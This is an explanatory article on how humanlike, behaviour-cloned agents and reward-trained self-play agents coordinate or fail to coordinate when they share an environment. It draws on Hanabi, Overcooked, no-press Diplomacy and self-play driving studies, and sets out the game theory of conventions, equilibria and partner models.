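# Coordination between humanlike and non-humanlike AI agents sharing one environment

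## What are humanlike and non-humanlike agents?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it. The environment may be a card game, a road, a market or a simulated town, and it often contains other agents. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Most current policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the task their developers trained them to do.

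A humanlike agent is trained to reproduce human behaviour, or is kept close to it while learning something else. A reward-trained agent learns to maximise a numerical score, with no pressure to do so as a person would. Humanlikeness is a matter of degree, and many agents fall between the two. The distinction matters when both kinds share an environment, because each agent's performance then depends on what the other does.

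### Two training routes

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to make a humanlike agent. Developers collect records of people acting and split them into pairs of what the person could observe (o) and what they did next (a). Without using any reward, they then adjust the agent's policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded human actions as probable as possible under the policy.

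Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built agents this way for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from their partners. A team can score up to 25 points, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. The researchers trained a network on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live to predict the move the human player made on each turn. Cloning also works with much larger and messier datasets. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a video game agent by cloning the play in 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games.

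In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and needs no examples. It tries different actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. In self-play, the other agents in the environment are copies of the learner, so they improve as it does and no human has to take part.

A driving agent from the University of Tartu is a good example of a non-humanlike agent. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) put 32 simulated vehicles at a time on small sections of a map of their city. The vehicles earned reward for reaching waypoints and keeping to their lanes, and lost it for hitting things or crossing a red light. One version of the agent trained on 57 years of simulated driving and no human driving data. The team then set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts, with one car on the main road and another behind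 a stop line on a side road, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed. None collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of what a human driver there would expect. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the yielding changed in only one of the 63 encounters.

The cars found a reliable way of passing each other that made almost no use of the road markings, because the team's reward included no penalty for the stop lines. The red-light penalty applied only to the incoming lane, and in another simulator the agent sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to avoid it.

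### Agents in between

Developers often combine the two routes. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their Hanabi clones further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the original clone, called the anchor policy. The resulting two-player agents averaged about 23 points with copies of themselves, three or four more than the original clones. Training a clone without the penalty produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both, which shows that starting from a human clone is not enough to keep an agent humanlike when it is then trained on rewards.

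Human data can also influence an agent through its training partner. In BR-BC, a method the same team tested, a reward-trained agent practises with a behavioural clone as its teammate. The clone imitates people, while the agent learns only whatever scores well alongside it.

Language models are the most widely used intermediate case. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a large body of mostly human text, which is behavioural cloning applied to writing. They then train the models on rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or solutions that pass a check. How far this second stage moves a model from human behaviour depends on the model and the task. Training on human text also doesn't guarantee that a model will play games as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, in two-player Hanabi with humanlike partners,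 without training it for the game. It averaged 5.43 points, and 9.91 when the prompt described the conventions that hanab.live players use. The team ran only 100 test games, and models have improved a great deal since.

### How researchers measure humanlikeness

Researchers most often measure how humanlike an agent is by testing how well it predicts people's actions. They take situations from human records that the agent did not see in training and count how often its preferred action is the one the person took. In chess, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that Maia, an engine cloned from human games, matched over 52% of human moves at its best, against at most 46% for Leela, an engine trained by self-play. *CogniPlay* (2025) points out that no predictor can be expected to reach 100%, because people do not always make the same move in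 the same position.

Behavioural statistics compare overall patterns rather than individual actions. The best-known test of this kind in driving comes from Waymo, the driverless-car company. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. The agent drives each recorded scene several times, and the score reflects how probable the real human trajectory is given those attempts. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the score covers speed and acceleration, distance and time to collision with other road users, and how well vehicles respect lanes and road edges. A simpler statistic, used for Hanabi, is how often players give a hint when they can. Human players in the two-player records did so on 47% of those turns, and the two agents that Dizdarević and colleagues built to stand in for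 them did so on 45% and 48%.

Researchers can also measure how humanlike an agent is by asking people. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), judges compared human movement through a video game with an agent's and picked the more humanlike. An agent passed if the judges' success rate did not differ significantly from chance. This criterion is generous because a small panel of judges can fail to detect a real difference. Human judging is also slow, so *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) proposes training a model to predict the judges' verdicts. Other measures sometimes agree with human judges. For example, in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) devised a statistical test for the behaviour of game characters, and its results were consistent with anonymous human judgements.

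They need not agree, though. One reason is that an agent can predict people's choices better by always making the most common choice than by matching how often people make each one. Suppose that people at a fork go left 60% of the time and right 40%. An agent that always goes left predicts them correctly 60% of the time, while an agent that copies their proportions exactly predicts them correctly only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

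A clone's errors also accumulate, because it learns from situations that people reached, and one odd move can put it in a situation that no person in the records ever faced. One of the three-player Hanabi clones predicted about half of the human moves it was tested on, which is respectable when several sensible moves are usually available, but it scored zero in 76% of its games with copies of itself. The lowest score in the 1,221 three-player human games that the team released was 14. Judges can assess only what they watch, and an agent that moves convincingly for a minute may still make choices over an hour that few people would make.

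A high score for humanlikeness doesn't guarantee competence, either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared driving agents on Waymo's realism score. A model trained by imitation scored 0.755 and a pure self-play agent 0.680, but when every car in the scene ran the same policy, the imitation model had a collision rate of 6.1% and the self-play agent 1.0%. The contrast is even larger in Hanabi, where an agent can work well with humanlike partners while playing very differently from them. Among the two-player methods that Dizdarević and colleagues tested with limited human data or none, a plain clone was the best predictor of human moves, with an error of 0.86 (lower is better), but it averaged only 2.12 points with humanlike partners. BR-BC had one of the worst errors, 10.82, and averaged 19.41 points.

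### Games, equilibria and the side of the road

Game theory lets us say exactly when agents are compatible. The usual model is a Markov game, which *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines roughly as follows. The game has n players and a set S of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. Player i has a set of actions Aᵢ. When all the players have acted, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and each player i receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Player i often sees only part of the state, an observation oᵢ, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that observation.

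Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everybody except player i. The value Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is the total reward that player i can expect, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Then:

- A best response to π₋ᵢ is a policy πᵢ that makes Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) as large as possible.
- An equilibrium is a set of policies (π₁, …, πₙ) in which every πᵢ is a best response to the others, so that no player gains by changing alone.

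The smallest useful example is a game with one state in which two drivers each choose to drive on the left or the right. Each driver gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention around a game of this form, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies it to choosing a side of the road.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
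|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver keeps right, the best response is to keep right, and likewise for left. Both matching pairs are therefore equilibria, and their payoffs are the same. It is also an equilibrium for both drivers to toss a coin, since each then has an expected payoff of ½ whichever side it picks and can't gain by changing, but this wouldn't be called a convention.

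A convention requires more than an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's account, in which a convention is a regularity that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and wants to follow as long as the others do. A different regularity must also have been able to serve instead. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Machine-learning researchers drop that requirement, which is sensible because it is hard to say what common knowledge would mean for a pair of neural networks. For them, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and following it benefits an agent only if the others follow it too.

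Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to travel around a small grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. They repeated the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the agents learned to drive on the left and in others on the right, and both conventions worked well within the groups that had learned them. When the researchers put an agent from one kind of run with nine agents from the other, its reward fell because its policy was a best response to the agents it had trained with.

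### Kinds of partner, kinds of test

In a common-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. Hanabi and the road game above are examples. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests overlap only in part. Real driving is mixed-motive, as Cornelisse and colleagues note, because each driver has their own destination but still needs everyone else's cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a phone call drops and whoever calls back pays for it. If one person calls and the other waits, the caller gets 1 and the one who waits gets 2. If both call or both wait, both get 0. Each would rather wait than call, but would rather pay than not talk. Failure is harder to diagnose in such a game, because if neither person calls, they could have misunderstood each other or each could be holding out for the other to pay. Chess is zero-sum, meaning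 that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to coordinate.

"Self-play" can refer to a test as well as a training method. In the test, researchers have an agent play with copies of itself and record the score. In cross-play, they have separately trained agents play together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the difference with robots that have to swerve around each other. Each self-play training run settles on left or right at random, so a robot never crashes with its own copies but crashes half the time with robots from other runs. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play between runs of the same training method from cross-play between different methods. Pairing a humanlike agent with a reward-trained one is always cross-play between different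 methods.

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork, two research problems built on cross-play, have confusingly similar names. In zero-shot coordination, all agents use a learning method agreed in advance, train separately and then have to coordinate when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) specifies that the agents get no data about each other's behaviour and no time to adjust once play begins. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates may have any origin, and researchers typically let the agent learn about them as it plays. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), zero-shot coordination has become a key benchmark for coordination between people and AI. However, people have not trained by the agreed method, and neither has a model trained to imitate them, so coordinating with either is ad hoc teamwork. A good zero-shot result makes success with them plausible,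 but that success still needs to be tested.

### What the labels do not imply

A humanlike agent resembles people, including in their faults. An agent that faithfully imitates impatient drivers cuts in, and one that imitates poker players bluffs. Being humanlike is separate from being cooperative and from being aligned, which means pursuing what the agent's developers or users intend.

Humanlike agents can be strong. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that chess clones of weaker players appear to outplay the people they imitate, because individual players' mistakes average away. Clones of strong players still play worse than the originals. But when the team let chess and Go clones look ahead a few moves while staying close to the human style of play they had learned, some versions won more than 90% of games against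 the plain clone and also predicted human moves better. Making an agent weaker does not necessarily make it more humanlike. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could search, the standard way of making it beatable, and found that stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of almost all players, including weak ones.

Training without human examples also does not produce hostile or reckless agents. The Tartu car received no reward for courtesy to pedestrians but still yielded to 85% of those already crossing, though mostly by passing close behind them instead of stopping. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a driving policy that covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data, looked realistic compared with human driving, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. However, Cornelisse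 and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in its reward, so its developers' ideas about good driving still shaped the policy.

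## Why do agents that each play well fail together?

A cooperative task usually has many equilibria, and self-play settles on whichever one it happens to reach. Nothing in the training favours the equilibrium that people use, because no people take part and the reward can be the same for every convention, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right.

The number of equilibria can grow very quickly with the number of agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. The destinations can be divided up in 4! = 24 ways, and a team needs only one of them. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves, but averaged only 77 when teamed with agents from separate training runs. Each agent could still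 reach a destination, but the mixed teams had no shared rule about who should go where.

Self-play doesn't necessarily find the best equilibrium, either. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each make k moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves. The team can score in two ways:

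- It gets S points if the first player's first move and the second player's last move are both left. The other moves don't matter.
- It gets G points if the first player opens with right, the second player finishes with right, and every other move is left.

Anything else scores 0. At the start of training, both players move at random. Opening with left then scores S/2 on average, because the second player finishes with left half the time. Opening with right scores only G/2²ᵏ⁻¹ on average, because all the remaining 2k − 1 moves have to be correct. With three moves each, that is G/32, so the first updates push the players towards S unless G is more than 16 times as large. The more often they open with left, the less they learn about opening with right, and standard algorithms typically end up at S. Two people who could talk beforehand would agree on whichever scored more. If one player has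 learned to play for S and the other for G, they score 0 every time.

### Why two-player contests are different

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, and they beat people without ever having practised with one. They can do so because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game comes with a guarantee. Write V(π, σ) for the score that a player with policy π can expect against an opponent with policy σ. The opponent's score is −V(π, σ). Suppose that self-play has found an equilibrium (π\*, σ\*). Since σ\* is a best response to π\*, it makes the first player's score as small as any opponent can. So for every possible opponent σ:

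V(π\*, σ) ≥ V(π\*, σ\*)

A clumsy or eccentric opponent can only help. In a common-reward game, though, σ\* is the policy that makes the shared score as large as possible, and the inequality turns round:

V(π\*, σ) ≤ V(π\*, σ\*)

In the competitive game, an agent will score at least as well against a new opponent as it does in self-play. In the cooperative game, its self-play score is the most it can expect with a new partner, and how much lower the pair will score depends entirely on that partner.

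*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a branch because it could earn both players 8 points. The human makes a mistake there too, and they get 1, the worst result available.

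### DORA and the one-against-six test

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested self-play on two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy. "No-press" means that the players can't talk to each other. In the standard game, seven players compete for control of Europe on a map with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of those wins. On each turn, all players simultaneously give an order to each of their units. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit, or help to carry an army across water. A player can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, so there are often more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn.

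If the game ends in a draw, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

The team's agent, DORA, learned the game without human examples. One neural network estimates how well each player will do from a given position, and another proposes sets of orders. On each turn of a practice game, DORA takes up to 50 proposals for each player, estimates the outcomes of different combinations, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn. It usually plays according to this equilibrium, and training adjusts both networks to match it. Because the proposal network could easily leave out a good move that it had never tried, DORA also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising sets of orders and keeps the best variation if it would do better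 against the equilibrium.

In the two-player version, France against Austria, the theoretical guarantee applies, at least to an idealised form of the algorithm that considers every legal action and visits every position infinitely often. The real DORA can do neither, but it averaged 78% over 26 games against five of the variant's leading human players, after a correction for luck. But its equilibrium was only approximate. An agent trained purely to beat a fixed copy of DORA won about 90% of the time.

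With seven players the guarantee no longer holds. The game is still zero-sum overall, but two players can both gain by coordinating at the expense of a third. To test how well agents fit in with each other, the researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another. Besides DORA, they used DipNet, a network trained to imitate human games, and SearchBot, which adds a search for good moves to a similar network. They also built an agent that started from human play and then improved by self-play. The table gives the lone agent's score.

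| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each score below an even share of 14.3% when one plays alone among six copies of the other. DORA scores 11.0%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and SearchBot scores 1.1%. If strength were all that mattered, the better of the two would score above 14.3%, as SearchBot does among DipNets and the human-started agent does among SearchBots. DORA's score is not far below an even share, but a lone DORA gets no advantage from the skills that let six DORAs hold a lone SearchBot close to zero.

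Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the way support works in Diplomacy. A unit attacking a defended location usually needs another unit's support, and the support order has to name the exact move that the attacker makes. If two allied players each have an army next to an enemy location, either can attack while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well. The plan fails if both attack, because their armies block each other, or if both give support, because then neither attacks. The players can't discuss who will attack, so they have to rely on habit. When an outsider plays with six copies of another agent, the copies share the same habits, but the outsider may not. It often gets no support when it attacks, and it may support moves that its ally doesn't make, while the six copies can take territory with each other's help.

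The researchers also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six of the first. Both scores are far below an even share of one seventh, so a difference in strength can't explain them. Neither agent had seen a human game, and both had learned by the same method. An agent can therefore be an outsider even among non-humanlike agents if it has learned different habits from theirs.

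These percentages don't measure how different two agents' habits are. DORA did better among SearchBots than among six copies of a sibling DORA, probably because the DORAs are much tougher opponents.

Starting from human play helped, but more self-play gradually undid some of the benefit. The human-started agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. During this training, the proposal network used in its practice games stayed frozen in its human-trained state. When that network could change too, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3% when it was frozen.

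### Cooking with clones and people

Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Both cooks can see everything and their interests are identical, so bluffing or selfishness can't explain a poor score.

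The team recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, divided the records into two sets, and trained a behavioural clone on each. Agents could train with one clone, while the other, the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, in which three agents practise with each other and modified copies of the best regularly replace the worst. A third group learned a best response to the fixed training clone, the method that the Hanabi researchers later tested as BR-BC. In most kitchens these agents began with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the clone, because otherwise they tended to stand back and let the clone do the cooking.

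Agents from self-play and population-based training did very well with their own kind but much worse with the human proxy, where they struggled even to match a plain clone's score. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker cook. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy itself and used its score as a benchmark for what was possible with that partner. The self-play agents fell well short of it. The agents trained with the clone came closer, although they had never trained with the proxy.

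The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agents did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, they also did better than pairs of people had. They were less impressive in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone imitated people poorly.

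The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because people adapt and the proxy couldn't. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks have to move around a central counter, and it works equally well for both to go clockwise or both to go anticlockwise (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*). The self-play agents usually stuck to one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into the human player until the person gave way. The statistical evidence is also a little fragile. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many because the participant was mainly getting in the agent's way, and with those games included the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

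Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh later tested their own self-play agents alongside clone-trained ones in the same five kitchens. The table shows the average number of soups each pair delivered.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Two self-play agents | Two clone-trained agents | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | Avoiding collisions | 4.36 | 4.83 | 4.51 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | Dividing the work to suit each cook's position | 7.84 | 2.95 | 4.52 |
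| **Coordination Ring** | Moving round in the same direction | 3.47 | 2.81 | 2.38 |
| **Forced Coordination** | Neither cook can make a soup alone | 5.98 | 2.06 | 0.25 |
| **Counter Circuit** | Passing onions over a counter | 5.72 | 2.20 | 1.13 |

In the last three kitchens the mixed pair did worse than either matched pair, so the weaker agent's lack of skill can't fully explain the loss. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other completely, the mixed pair averaged one soup in every four games. In Cramped Room there was almost nothing to lose. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook can make soup alone, so a strong agent can make up for a partner it doesn't understand. The clone-trained agent learned to work only with an imitation of a person, so these figures are indirect evidence about people.

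### Different conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues themselves raised another possible explanation for these failures. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone sees a wider range of situations. Perhaps that variety helps, and the clone's resemblance to a person doesn't matter.

They thought unfamiliar situations were an unlikely cause of the failure, for two reasons. Population-based training is supposed to add variety, but its agents failed in the same way. So did a planning program that recomputed a nearly optimal joint plan after every step, and unfamiliar situations should not have affected it. Neither reason is conclusive. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, note that agents who learn together in a population tend to settle on one very specific equilibrium,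 which leaves little variety. The planner did badly largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as it did.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows that one of the two explanations can apply without the other. In its Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly from whether its number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers, so the players don't need a convention. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because they had seen only the few bulbs that their own partners used. An agent trained with a randomly acting Alice got a perfect score with everyone.

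The team then tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten that began their practice games in situations taken from games between different agents. The second ten still practised only with themselves, so they could not agree on conventions with one another. The table shows the average scores of pairs from different training runs, with the self-play score in brackets.

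| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 257 (259) | 255 (259) |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 (278) | 276 (277) |
| **Coordination Ring** | 96 (214) | 198 (269) |
| **Forced Coordination** | 138 (199) | 193 (200) |
| **Counter Circuit** | 59 (163) | 140 (184) |

Much of the failure came from unfamiliar situations. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the gap. The largest remaining gap, 71 points, was in Coordination Ring, where the agents have to choose a direction.

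Varied practice helps much less when agents have to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the counter, which meant nothing to a cook from another run. In one of these kitchens, they averaged 154 when paired with themselves and −55 with agents from other runs, since a wrong delivery loses points. Agents trained from varied starting situations averaged 156 and −17. Such training can get a cook used to seeing an onion on the counter without teaching it what its partner means by it.

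DORA's scores against six SearchBots could have two causes. There is good reason to expect conventions to clash in Diplomacy, because players give simultaneous orders that have to match. But six SearchBots will also lead a game into positions that DORA rarely saw in training, where its estimates may be poor. Bakhtin and colleagues regard their results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria, but the one-against-six scores alone can't separate the two causes.

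Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether it learned more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined agents trained by self-play in a large variety of generated kitchens. These agents do work better with new partners, including people, but separately trained ones still formed different conventions. Starting in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Training in many kitchens makes an agent less likely to be confused by a new one, but it doesn't let the agent predict which way its next partner will go.

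Making agents more robust can also make them worse at ordinary play. Knott and colleagues wrote tests for awkward moments in Overcooked, such as a partner who stands still or a counter cluttered with plates. None of their agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Starting training from more varied situations improved the agents' test scores but lowered their average reward in ordinary games.

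### When the majority sets the convention

So far each agent has faced one kind of partner at a time. In a mixed population, an agent may meet partners that follow different conventions, and its best choice depends on how common each convention is.

Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and neither can tell in advance what the other will do. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both follow the humanlike convention, 1.5 if both follow an alternative found through self-play, and 0 if they follow different conventions.

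| | Partner follows humanlike convention | Partner follows alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent follows humanlike convention** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent follows alternative** | 0 | 1.5 |

Let p be the proportion of partners who follow the humanlike convention. An agent that follows it too can expect p × 1, and an agent that follows the alternative can expect (1 − p) × 1.5. The humanlike convention is the better choice when:

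p > 1.5(1 − p), so 2.5p > 1.5, so p > 0.6

An adaptable agent should therefore follow the humanlike convention only if more than 60% of the agents it meets do. In general, if the humanlike convention gives a reward of a and the alternative gives b, the threshold is b/(a + b). Even an alternative with three times the reward would be the wrong choice in a population where more than 75% followed the humanlike convention. Self-play trains an agent as if no other agents followed the humanlike convention, and training with a human clone trains it as if they all did. Either assumption can be a mistake if the real population is different.

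By the same arithmetic, a population can get stuck with the worse convention. If 70% of the agents are clones of people and can't change, while the other 30% can adapt, an adaptable agent expects at least 0.7 from the humanlike convention and at most 0.45 from the alternative, so it follows the clones. Everyone then gets 1 per meeting, although everyone could get 1.5 if the clones were able to switch.

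Even if every agent could change, switching one at a time would lower the average payoff before raising it. When a proportion p follows the humanlike convention, the average payoff is p² + 1.5(1 − p)². This is 1 when everyone is humanlike, falls to 0.6 when 40% have switched, and returns to 1 only when 80% have. An agent that considers only its own next meeting has no reason to switch first.

A population can also get stuck split between two conventions, and do worse than if everyone followed either one. Suppose half the agents are clones and half are adaptable but currently follow the alternative. The clones average 0.5 and the adaptable agents 0.75. If all the adaptable agents adopted the humanlike convention together, everyone would get 1. But an adaptable agent that switched alone would match only the clones, and its payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

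## How do the two kinds of agent misread each other?

A partner model is an agent's expectation of how another agent will act. Some planning programs contain explicit code that predicts the partner's next move. Most trained agents have no such easily identified component, and their expectations show only in their behaviour. For example, an agent playing a cook may wait by a pot as if its partner will bring the last onion. Saying that such an agent "expects" something means only that its policy would work well if the expectation were true.

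| Agent | Partner it expects | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play agent** | A copy of itself | Relies on habits that its partner doesn't have |
| **Behavioural clone** | A person | Takes a move to mean what it would mean from a person |
| **Agent trained with a clone** | That clone | Doesn't allow for a partner that adapts |
| **Joint planner** | A near-optimal player | Counts on efficient moves that never come |

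### Where the expectations come from

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, people use both pots, but Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The team also found that the self-play policies predicted people's actions in these games badly, while the clones predicted them reasonably well, which fits the idea that a bad partner model was part of the problem.

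A joint planner makes a different mistake by expecting its partner to play optimally. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one pot needs one more onion and another pot holds a finished soup. The best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to fetch a plate, but the person sets off for a plate. The agent expects the person to turn round, so it keeps walking towards the plates too. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because each new plan contains the same assumption.

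Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy human moves without training it to predict its partner. People chose those moves when playing with other people, so the moves make sense only if the partner responds as a person would. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair of Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A clone of human players would take "red" as information about which cards are red.

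Reward-trained agents sometimes learn to expect partners unlike themselves. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), several agents each learned Hanabi by playing with a rule-based program. When the researchers then paired these agents with copies of themselves, all but one averaged below 5 points out of 25. The agents had learned to rely on the programs they practised with, and their own copies were unfamiliar partners.

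Practising with a human clone gives an agent more suitable expectations, but only where the clone is realistic. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, point out that reward training gives an agent an incentive to exploit the clone's errors, which it can do by steering the game into situations that human pairs rarely reach and where the clone has little data. A slightly wrong model can also do more harm than a crude one. Carroll and colleagues' planner did well with an exact model of the human proxy. With the other clone as its model, it sometimes got stuck in loops with the proxy and did worse than the planner that expected optimal play.

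### A hint with two meanings

A small example shows how much damage a wrong partner model can do. The numbers are illustrative. In a game like Hanabi, suppose that a card in the listener's hand is playable with probability 30%. The listener learned a convention in self-play under which its partner gives a certain hint for 80% of playable cards and 10% of other cards. When the hint comes, Bayes' rule gives:

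P(playable | hint) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

But the partner is humanlike and uses this hint for something else, perhaps to warn against discarding the card. It gives the hint with the same probability q whether or not the card is playable. The correct calculation is then:

P(playable | hint) = 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7q) = 30%

The hint says nothing about whether the card is playable, so neither does its absence. The listener misreads both.

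| | Listener's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner gives the hint** | 77% | 30% |
| **Partner doesn't give it** | 9% | 30% |

If the listener plays every hinted card, it expects to be wrong 23% of the time but is wrong 70% of the time. The third mistake ends the game. By the listener's estimate, that should happen after about 13 such plays on average, but it happens after about four.

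If the self-play agent gives the hint instead, the hint is informative, but the humanlike agent receiving it still puts the chance that the card is playable at 30% and probably leaves a playable card in its hand. The pair loses time and perhaps a point. In Hanabi, reading too much into a hint is therefore more dangerous than reading too little. Off-belief learning targets the more dangerous error by training agents not to read private conventions into each other's moves.

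### Models of imperfect players

Researchers who want to predict people rarely assume perfect play. A common alternative is noisy choice, in which people usually pick better options and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the model gives its probability as:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. With β = 2, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 88% of the time. If the gap in value doubles, this rises to 98%.

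Yang and colleagues rely on a looser version of this idea, that people generally act closer to optimally than at random. They note that training a clone from a randomly initialised network amounts to starting from the assumption that people behave randomly. When they instead started from a self-play agent's network and then fitted it to human records, they needed much less human data.

Modeling a reward-trained agent as a noisy chooser with a very large β gives wrong predictions in a coordination game. When keeping left and keeping right are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 50% for every value of β, but a self-play agent that has settled on the left keeps left nearly every time.

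The formula also needs values, which depend on what the partner will do. In the Cramped Room kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents stuck to one route for delivering soup even when a person was standing in the way. Choosing that route with the person there was a serious mistake, which an agent that chooses noisily but has accurate values should seldom make. The self-play agents had learned the route's value with partners that kept out of the way.

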